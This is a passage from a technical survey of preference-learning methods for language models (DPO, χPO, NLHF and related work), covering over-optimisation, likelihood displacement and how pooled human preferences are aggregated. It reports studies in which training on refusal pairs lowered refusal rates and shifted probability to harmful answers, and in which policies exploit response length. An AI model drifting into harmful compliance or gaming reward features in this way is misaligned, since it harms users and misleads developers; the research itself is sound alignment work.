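Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that made three successive choices from three options each, giving 27 possible paths. They trained it to imitate three of the paths, then gave it a single comparison between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the data, and could also lower the probability of the preferred path. Repeated DPO runs moved the probability to different paths, as one would expect if many policies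 fit the comparison equally well.

DPO's derivation includes a KL penalty, so why doesn't the penalty prevent this? Nguyen and colleagues answer by expanding the loss for a small implicit reward gap $g$:

$$-\log\sigma(g)\approx \log 2-\frac{g}{2}+\frac{g^2}{8}.$$

The linear term widens the gap and the squared term limits it. If the pairs came from the current policy, the squared term would push the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. In offline training, the pairs come at best from the reference policy, so the two directions match closely only near the start of training. In an example with four responses, they were nearly the same when β was large, but they diverged as β shrank and could oppose each other.

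Over-optimisation may also come from errors in the token-level values described earlier, which depend on every possible next token, including those absent from the comparisons. Suppose the reference model gives some unseen token a probability of 1%, and the trained model overestimates that token's value by 1. This raises the estimated value of the preceding text by only 0.017 at β=1, but by 0.54 at β=0.1. Errors about unseen tokens can therefore spread backwards through a response, and they spread more when the penalty is weak. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues suggested this cause but did not test it separately.

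### Likelihood displacement

The preferred and rejected responses often both lose probability to unseen responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) investigated this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced both kinds with very little data. Each prompt asked a model whether it agreed with a statement, and the answer was a single token. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on one prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts.

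| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |

The experiment used one prompt and one-token responses, so conflicting examples or long responses can't be responsible. The paper's explanation is geometric. A language model scores each possible next token by multiplying an internal vector, which represents the text so far, by a vector for that token. A DPO step moves the internal vector towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's.

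For example, if these vectors were single numbers, "Yes" might be at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" would move the internal number in the direction 2 − 3 = −1. A step of −1 would change the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 2, −2 and −3. "No" would gain on "Never", as intended, but only the score of "Yes" would rise. Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which helps "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

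For longer responses, they derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the winner and the loser, then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2.$$

A higher score means the two responses in a pair are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much probability the preferred responses lost. Similarity in wording, measured by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict this loss.

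### When training to refuse reduces refusals

Displacement can undo the behaviour that the comparisons favour. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every request, and the researchers labelled a refusal as better than an answer that complied. The models already refused most of the time, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. The researchers used a separate reward model to rank those.

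Training reduced Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Both models' rates fell by similar amounts on held-out test requests. No label had favoured compliance over refusal, and the researchers had not asked for helpfulness. Learning which of two refusals was better made refusals in general less likely, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers.

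Choosing between refusals at random gave similar results, so the separate reward model did not cause the drop in refusals. Training only on pairs of refusals was enough to cause it, and so was training only on pairs in which both answers complied. The second result is harder to explain, because one would expect moving probability away from harmful answers to increase refusals.

### Is a falling likelihood always a fault?

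Some fall is almost unavoidable. Developers often prepare the reference by fine-tuning it on the preferred responses, which then resemble samples from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues point out that, in that case,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right]\approx-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is negative as soon as the policy changes at all. For example, if the reference writes two preferred responses equally often and the policy shifts to 90% and 10%, their average log-probability falls by 0.51, even if the shift is an improvement. In their experiments, win rates first rose and then fell as this average dropped. A moderate fall therefore went with better summaries, and a large one with worse.

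Razin and colleagues agree that displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Whether displacement is harmful depends on which responses gain the probability. A developer can't tell this from the loss or the preferred response's likelihood, and has to sample from the policy and read or test the outputs.

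### Longer answers

Length is the best-known feature that direct methods exploit. Park and colleagues found that models trained with DPO write longer and longer responses as training continues, even after their win rate stops improving. If raters chose the longer response somewhat more often, DPO can amplify that tendency far beyond anything in the comparison data.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how well response length alone explains the variation in implicit reward. Length explained more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and more when the policy stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a policy with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference, relies on the simplest features available. A stronger KL penalty may therefore reduce over-optimisation overall but make the policy more dependent on length.

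In the same study, a version of DPO that penalises length had a higher win rate after correcting for length. But its win rate still rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the decline may have been even worse than without the penalty. This suggests that direct methods can over-optimise more than length.

### χPO's stronger penalty

χPO, from Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, changes one line of DPO. It adds the probability ratio itself to the logarithm in the implicit reward:

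$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right).$$

The new term makes little difference while the policy stays near the reference. But when a response becomes 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference, the logarithm is only 6.9, while the ratio is 1,000. Adding the term corresponds to adding a χ² penalty to the KL penalty. The earlier bound on an old reward model's error uses the same χ² distance, so this distance is a natural measure of how far to trust the comparisons.

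With rewards between 0 and 1 and β=0.1, χPO's optimum can make a response at most about 9 times as likely as it was under the reference, while the ordinary optimum can make it up to 22,000 times as likely. In the earlier example, the reference produces a flawed response one time in a million, and a capped reward model gives it 5 points. At β=0.1, the ordinary optimum produces that response almost always, and χPO's optimum produces it about 0.005% of the time. However, χPO also keeps an excellent response rare if the reference rarely produces it.

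Huang and colleagues prove that, with $n$ comparisons, χPO's true reward is at most on the order of $\sqrt{C/n}$ below that of any given policy, where $C$ measures how well the reference's responses cover that policy. DPO's guarantees depend instead on the worst-covered policy. For example, suppose the reference writes a passable answer half the time, a useless one almost half the time, and each of two other answers 0.05% of the time. One of these rare answers is excellent and the other is useless, but only comparisons could show which.

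With 1,000 comparisons, the chance that neither rare answer appears in the data is about one in seven. Suppose neither does, and the learner guesses wrongly. If the passable answer is worth 0.5 and the excellent one 1, the policies at β=0.05 are as follows:

| Policy | Passable answer | Rare useless answer | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
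| χPO | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |

At β=0.15, DPO would score 0.47, so careful tuning nearly closes the gap in this example. Huang and colleagues construct a more complex case in which no value of β is good enough. They also show that a common fix, adding an imitation loss to DPO, fails in such cases unless the policy class has a convexity property that language models lack.

The guarantee holds only if the policy class contains the optimum for the new penalty, rewards have known limits, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model. Reaching the $\sqrt{C/n}$ rate also requires a β suited to $C$, but $C$ isn't known in advance. A β that works for every policy replaces $\sqrt C$ with $C$ in the rate, so if $C$ is 100, the same accuracy requires about 100 times as many comparisons.

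The compared responses must also come from the reference model. This condition does not hold for UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many models, including GPT-4. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO for this situation. It trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and gives each response the lowest probability that any of them assigns, after rescaling. A response therefore stays unlikely if only one policy gives it a high probability, perhaps by accident.

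After training on UltraFeedback, PEPO beat its starting model 76.1% of the time with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for χPO. PEPO's win rates also levelled off instead of falling when the ensemble was large enough. But it has to run every policy in the ensemble to write a response, and it doesn't produce a single model that developers can train further. The number of comparisons required for its guarantee grows with the square of the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useless for free text.

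### Reweighting old comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues keep DPO's loss but multiply each pair's contribution by

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another. A pair counts for more if the current policy is more likely than the reference to write both responses. If each response is three times as likely under the policy, the weight is 9, and if each is a tenth as likely, the weight is 0.01. On average, the weighted loss equals the online DPO loss if the pairs come from the reference and the reference can write everything the policy can.

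A few very large weights could dominate training, so the method caps them, and developers have to tune the cap. The weights also can't supply judgements on responses missing from the data, but they can stop training from making the policy worse. As the compared responses lose probability, their weights shrink, and so do the updates. On the summarisation task with a weak penalty, the policy settled at about 30 nats from the reference and kept its win rate. Of the earlier repairs tested, only χPO also avoided the decline.

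On dialogue and general chat, no method won everywhere.

| Method | Win rate on Anthropic's dialogue data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.81% | 5.39 |
| DPO with imitation loss | 66.5% | 5.77% | 5.29 |
| DPO with length penalty | 58.0% | 3.71% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.85% | 5.09 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | 74.0% | 6.33% | 5.44 |

GPT-4 judged all three tests, and any bias it has towards long answers would put the length penalty at a disadvantage. The methods also used the same β, 0.05, which implies much stronger regularisation for χPO than for DPO. The table is therefore stronger evidence that importance weighting does no harm than it is that importance weighting beats a well-tuned χPO.

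### Dropping similar pairs, or using them differently

If similar pairs cause displacement, developers can leave them out. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest CHES scores, and DPO then increased refusals instead of reducing them. Adding an imitation loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but increased them less. They adjusted the score for length because filtering by the raw score tends to keep pairs with a longer preferred answer, which could teach the model to write longer answers.

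Computing the scores takes one pass through the data. The main drawback is the number of comparisons discarded. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs still worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Losing 85% of a dataset may be acceptable when the remaining pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer, but it would be a greater loss for a task in which the model needs to learn raters' subtle choices between two good answers.

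ComPO, the method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, tries to use such pairs safely. It first runs DPO on the pairs whose two responses have clearly different probabilities under the reference model. For the other pairs, it nudges the model's output layer in at least 1,600 random directions and checks whether each nudge makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It combines these yes-or-no results into one small update. Unlike DPO's loss, this check requires the preferred response to become more likely.

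| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO on all pairs | 24.1% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO without the close pairs | 23.9% | 14.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | The same, then ComPO | 26.2% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO on all pairs | 32.6% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO without the close pairs | 32.9% | 22.9% |
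| Llama 3 8B Instruct | The same, then ComPO | 35.8% | 23.1% |

Dropping the close pairs made little difference by itself, perhaps because two responses can be equally probable without being similar. ComPO then raised the length-controlled scores using only 100 of those pairs. Mistral's score fell on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, but this may be because its answers were shorter and the benchmark doesn't adjust for length.

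There is little direct evidence that ComPO prevents displacement. In a check on two models, the preferred response's likelihood never fell, but the log-probabilities changed by at most about 0.1, and the paper includes no test of refusals. ComPO also needed 30 GPUs, although each used little memory, and in most runs it changed only the output layer. A newer online version takes smaller steps when the policy's own responses drift from the reference. This raised Gemma 3 4B's Arena-Hard score from 57.7% to 63.3%, but the practical algorithm doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within a set distance of the reference.

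## What happens when people disagree with each other?

Most of the theory so far assumes that raters share one hidden reward, so when two of them choose differently, at least one has made a mistake. Real raters also choose differently because they want different things, but a reward model's input contains only the prompt and the response, not who judged it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from that input.

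### What one reward for everybody represents

They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of evenly sampled pairs, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards rank responses by their Borda score. This is the share of comparisons that a response wins, averaged over all its rivals, and it takes its name from an old voting rule. The result follows from the loss. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each response's reward is zero, which gives

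$$\sum_{b\neq a}P(a\succ b)=\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big).$$

The left side adds up how often response $a$ wins. The right side is larger for responses with higher rewards, so ranking responses by how often they win must give the same order as ranking them by reward.

A Borda ranking can contradict the majority. Suppose people disagree widely about response 1, but nearly all of them prefer response 2 to response 3.

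| Response | Wins against 1 | Wins against 2 | Wins against 3 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 55% | 64% | 59.5% |
| 2 | 45% | – | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | 36% | 5% | – | 20.5% |

Response 1 beats each of the other two responses, but response 2 gets the highest reward, so a model trained by RLHF with a weak KL penalty would write response 2 almost every time. That may be sensible, since fewer people dislike response 2. But the result depends on response 3 being in the data, because response 1 would have had the higher reward if raters had compared only responses 1 and 2.

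The table also shows why raters might misreport their preferences, a problem Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. People who favour response 1 can help it by choosing response 3 over response 2, even if they prefer response 2. If response 2 beat response 3 less than 74% of the time, response 1 would rank first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, such as following the preferences of one randomly chosen person.

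### Preference cycles

Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time.

Every response wins half of its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are equal when pairs are sampled evenly. RLHF and DPO then both return $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference policy always produces A, both methods still produce A every time, although two thirds of people prefer C.

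*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) derives a lower bound on the probability of such a cycle under a random model of preferences, and the bound approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. A cycle matters less if it involves only poor responses and another response beats them all.

### NLHF as a game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, drop the single score. They train a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts the chance that a random person prefers one to the other. They then look for the policy

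$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. Wang and colleagues had studied a similar goal earlier in 2023, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

The formula describes a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the chance of winning the comparison. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another policy. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival. In the cycle above, the equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time. A policy that wrote A more often would lose to a rival that wrote C more often.

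Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer. But the mixture comes from the cycle, and disagreement alone would not produce it. If one response beats every other, even by 51% to 49%, the equilibrium policy without a penalty produces only that response and does not reflect the minority's preferences.

They also define a KL-regularised game:

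$$P_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Each player now pays for moving away from the reference. This game has exactly one equilibrium, and it satisfies

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{P(y\succ\pi^*)/\beta}.$$

This is the RLHF solution with the reward replaced by a response's chance of beating one drawn from the policy. IPO uses the same kind of reward, but with fixed opponents. Suppose the reference gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. RLHF leaves these unchanged, while regularised NLHF at $\beta=0.1$ gives probabilities of about 0.58, 0.23 and 0.19. C gains because it beats A, the most common response. A also gains, because B is still more common than C.

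The paper also argues that RLHF is unstable near a tie, but this is only true without a KL penalty. In that case, if one group in a cycle is slightly smaller than the others, one response gets a slightly higher reward and RLHF produces only that response. In the paper's example, with groups of 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8%, the fitted rewards differ by at most about 0.02. With a KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$, RLHF would change the odds between two responses by at most about 22%.

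### How Nash-MD finds the equilibrium

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats three steps:

1. Build an opponent by moving the current policy slightly towards the reference: $\tilde\pi_t\propto\pi_t^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\eta\beta}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
2. Estimate each response's chance of beating that opponent.
3. Make the responses that win more often more likely: $\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\tilde\pi_t)}$.

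Many older methods for solving games guarantee only that the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, so developers would have to store them all. With Nash-MD, the latest policy itself converges to the equilibrium. After $T$ exact updates with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence of the equilibrium from the latest policy is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. At $\beta=0.1$, this bound falls to 0.01 nats after about 80,000 updates.

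For a language model, developers replace the exact update with reinforcement learning. They sample one response from the policy and one from the opponent, and use the preference model's prediction, minus the KL penalty, as the reward.

NLHF makes no assumption about how a person's utilities produce choices, but it needs a preference model that is accurate for the responses its policies generate. Munos and colleagues expect preference models to depend less than reward models on which pairs raters compared. A preference model fitted perfectly to unlimited data wouldn't depend on the choice of pairs at all, but the coverage problems described earlier remain when data is limited.

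The method also lacks a score for each response's quality, so the preference model can show that one response usually beats another, but not that both are bad. Ranking 64 candidate responses takes 64 scores from a reward model, but 2,016 comparisons if the preference model judges every pair. Where preferences are cyclic, the policy gives different answers to the same prompt by design.

### Self-play and tests on language models

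In self-play, the opponent is the current policy, with no reference policy mixed in. Training can be unstable when preferences form a cycle. If the policy mostly writes A, training moves it towards C, then B, then back to A. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that online IPO, a simple form of self-play, converges, but its analysis suggests a possible stability problem. As an alternative, the paper proposes Nash Prox, which adds a proximal point scheme, a standard technique for keeping each round's policy close to the previous one.

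Munos and colleagues compared these choices on a summarisation task, with a large PaLM 2 model as the judge. Nash-MD with a one-eighth share of the reference in its opponent beat RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons and self-play in 59.2%. Self-play beat RLHF in 48.9% of comparisons, but a policy trained only against the fixed reference did so in just 14.8%, so the choice of opponent matters. The researchers say the results do not show that NLHF is better than RLHF, because the two used different learned models and nobody tuned each method's settings.

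The theoretical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), from Rosset and colleagues, produces policies that approach the Nash equilibrium on average. The practical version is a form of online DPO that adds a stronger teacher model's response to the policy's own samples, keeps only pairs that an annotator model rated clearly differently, and uses the latest policy as the reference. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt the practical version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

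Over three rounds, the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. But the practical version of the method gives each response a single rating, so it can't represent cyclic preferences, and Tsai and colleagues note that the theory's guarantees don't carry over to it. The gains are therefore weak evidence about whether aiming for a Nash equilibrium helps. GPT-4o was also the teacher, the annotator and the judge, and each result comes from one run. Three changes, including removing the teacher's responses, each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, whereas varying the number of sampled responses from one to seven changed it by at most 2.1.

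Results from other methods are also inconclusive. Tsai and colleagues cite 42.6% for INPO, a self-play method that uses a pairwise preference model, and 44.7% for SimPO, which assumes a single score. The two methods started from different versions of Llama 3 8B.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) also looks for an equilibrium, but without any training. The method samples several responses from a fixed model, compares every pair with a preference model, solves the resulting small game, and draws the answer from the equilibrium. On Reddit summaries, it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. Its guarantee depends on global coverage, so it is vacuous for free text.

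### How much average utility can a method lose?

A method can win comparisons without making people better off. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this shortfall by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with choice sharpness $s$. Any KL limit applies equally to the method and the best policy it is compared with.

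Some loss is unavoidable because the logistic curve flattens. At $s=5$, a person who values one response 0.1 more than another chooses it 62% of the time, and a person who values it 1 more chooses it 99% of the time. The second utility difference is ten times as large, but it moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%. Pooled comparisons therefore undercount strong preferences.

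For NLHF, this undercounting is the only source of loss. Write $U(\pi)$ for a policy's average utility and $\ell=(\sigma(s)-\tfrac12)/s$ for the average slope of the logistic curve between 0 and $s$, per unit of its argument. The slope at zero is ¼, and straight-line bounds on the curve give

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\; s\left(\tfrac14\,U(\pi)-\ell\,U(\pi')\right).$$

The NLHF policy wins at least half the time against every allowed rival, including the one with the highest average utility, $\pi_{\mathrm{best}}$. The left side is then at least zero, so

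$$\frac{U(\pi_{\mathrm{best}})}{U(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})}\le\frac{1}{4\ell}=\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}},$$

or about $s/2$ when $s$ is large. If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, $s$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less when each person provides only one comparison.

Without a KL limit, the worst case for RLHF is at least about $s$ and at most of order $s^2$. With one, it can grow exponentially in $s$. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this setting. A version of their construction with $s=5$ shows how it happens:

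| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Wins against Z | 3.2% | 3.6% | – |

Suppose almost every comparison involves Z. The rewards of X and Y then depend on how each does against Z, and Y does slightly better because a few raters like it very much. Y therefore gets a higher reward than X, even though X would beat Y 71% of the time, because raters hardly ever see that pair. With no KL limit, this error does no harm, because Z has the highest reward and is also the best response.

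Now suppose the reference writes X and Y equally often and Z almost never, and the policy must stay within 0.69 nats of the reference. The policy can't write Z often under this limit, so RLHF can only choose between X and Y. It writes Y nearly every time, which gives people less than a sixth of the utility they would get from X. NLHF compares the policies that the limit allows and picks X. As $s$ grows, the minority needed to rank Y above X shrinks exponentially, and Y's average utility shrinks with it.

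Distortion also depends on how the pairs shown to raters are chosen. In the example above, each response in a pair is drawn independently, so X and Y face the same mix of opponents. If the draws are correlated, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, even for a fixed $s$. The earlier cycle helps explain why. If raters compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C, the fitted rewards put A 1.39 above C and predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when C would actually win two thirds of the time. In a longer cycle, such errors add up along the chain.

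*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, defends RLHF. Haghtalab is an author of both this paper and the earlier one. The new paper accepts the earlier theorem but attributes the distortion to a mismatch between the distribution of compared responses and the reference. In a representative regime, RLHF with clipped rewards has a distortion of order $sB$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $B$ bounds the log-ratio between the two distributions. When they match, the distortion is of order $s$, the best possible up to a constant. In the example, Z is common in the comparisons and almost absent from the reference, so $B$ is huge. Developers avoid this if they sample the responses they compare from the reference, but may not if they use a public dataset with responses from many other models.

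### When a mild majority outvotes a strong minority

No choice between these methods removes the basic limit. Suppose 60% of people value response A at 0.4 and B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. B has the higher average utility, 0.40 against 0.24. At $s=5$, A wins

$$0.6\,\sigma(2)+0.4\,\sigma(-5)\approx 53\%$$

of comparisons. Starting from an even reference, RLHF, DPO, IPO and NLHF all move towards A.

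More comparisons wouldn't help if each came from a different, anonymous person. The result would be the same 53% if everybody valued A just 0.025 more than B, and then A would be the right choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that comparisons with hidden context cannot always reveal which response has the higher average utility.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on the majority's mild preference makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which greatly harms the students who need them. But they also warn that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Average utility is a useful standard only if a utility of 1 means the same for everyone, and people's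 choices between responses can't show whether it does.

### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) keeps the single reward but changes how developers fit it. It shows that, under some assumptions about the data, the standard loss weights each person in proportion to how unpredictable their choices are, so people with strong views count for very little. Someone who picks each response half the time gets a weight of 0.25 on that pair, while someone who picks the same one 99% of the time gets about 0.01.

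Their estimator replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward model ranks each pair the way the rater did. This loss is lowest when the model ranks each pair as the majority does. If people's utility differences are spread symmetrically around the average difference, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so the estimator recovers the right ranking. In the table of responses 1, 2 and 3, it puts response 1 first. If opinions of response 1 vary symmetrically, response 1 also has the highest average utility, and the standard loss fails to rank it first.

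Symmetry is a restrictive assumption. It does not hold in the example of the mild majority, where the sign estimator picks A like every other method. It also does not hold in an example that Aouad and colleagues use against the standard loss, in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. The sign estimator picks the majority's option there too.

In a test on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real ones, and without assuming symmetry, the estimator got the population's average preference wrong on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the standard loss. It also reduced the angle between the estimated and true directions of average utility from 63° to 41°. The estimator doesn't require a record of who gave which label, but it learns more slowly. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight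 times as many comparisons.

### Modelling the groups behind the labels

Several answers from each person give more information than one. In the mild-majority example, one group picks A 88% of the time and the other picks B 99% of the time, so repeated choices would show which group feels more strongly. This works only if $s$ is the same for everyone, because a careful rater with mild views can make the same pattern of choices as a careless rater with strong views.

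Gölz and colleagues review several methods that sort raters into hidden groups, fit a reward model to each group, and combine the models. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of the worst-off group. In the example, without a KL penalty, the resulting policy would write A 71% of the time and B 29%, which gives both groups a utility of 0.29. This is fairer than always writing B, but the average utility is lower than the 0.40 from always writing B. Identifying the groups doesn't settle how to weigh them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these methods at least make that choice explicit, whereas pooling the labels imposes a rule that nobody chose.

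As an easier step, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the reward model output a range of possible scores for each response. A wide range suggests that the labels reflect different people or different instructions. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model information about which criterion each rater had used. The table shows how often each reward model scored a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt above a safe one, and how often its scores matched raters' judgements of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

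| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, using the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, using the low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring answers by the low end of the range penalises those that one set of raters liked and the other condemned. The test covered only reward models, so it does not show that a policy trained on these scores would resist jailbreaks.

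### Giving different people different answers

A chatbot doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. If it could tell the two groups in the mild-majority example apart, it could give A to one and B to the other, and average utility would rise to 0.64, compared with 0.40 for the best single response.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) does this for groups that the developer can observe, for example from users' settings. People may belong to several groups at once, so the developer can't simply train a separate policy for each group. The paper's algorithm uses one comparison per user to learn a single policy that takes group membership into account. With enough data, this policy meets the NLHF distortion limit within every group. The number of comparisons required grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is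 inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group.

In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary NLHF. The comparisons were simulated from the ratings, and the choice was among four fixed options, so the test is very different from generating open-ended text. Coffee is also an easy case because one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else. When raters disagree about whether a chatbot should help with a dangerous request, giving each user the answer their group prefers does not resolve the disagreement, because the answer can affect other people.

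## What changes in multi-step tasks and when there is no reference policy?

Most of the theory so far concerns a chatbot that writes one response and receives one judgement. A robot or a game-playing agent acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Raters usually compare short segments of its behaviour, as in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments, and the two segments may start and end in different situations. The same action can also have different results because of wind or a slippery floor. An agent that starts with random movements has no competent reference policy to stay near.

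### Where the derivations break

In reinforcement learning, the agent's current situation is its state, and the step from one state to the next is a transition. With a KL penalty at every step, the earlier formula for choosing the next token extends to any action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}.$$

As with tokens, $Q(s,a)$ is the highest regularised objective the agent can expect if it starts with $a$. The value of the state itself is $V(s)=\beta\log Z(s)$. If transitions are deterministic, $Q$ is the action's immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Adding up the log-ratios over a segment of $n$ steps then gives

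$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t+V(s_n)-V(s_0).$$

Two complete responses to the same prompt share $V(s_0)$, which cancels when they are compared, and $V(s_n)$ is zero because nothing follows. Only the rewards remain, so DPO's loss is correct. For two segments from the middle of a robot's run, the start and end values generally don't cancel.

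Random transitions cause a further problem because $Q$ averages over the possible next states, while the rater sees only one of them. Zhang and Ying (2024) point out in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* that DPO's derivation therefore covers language models, where the next state is the old text plus the new token, but not control problems in general.

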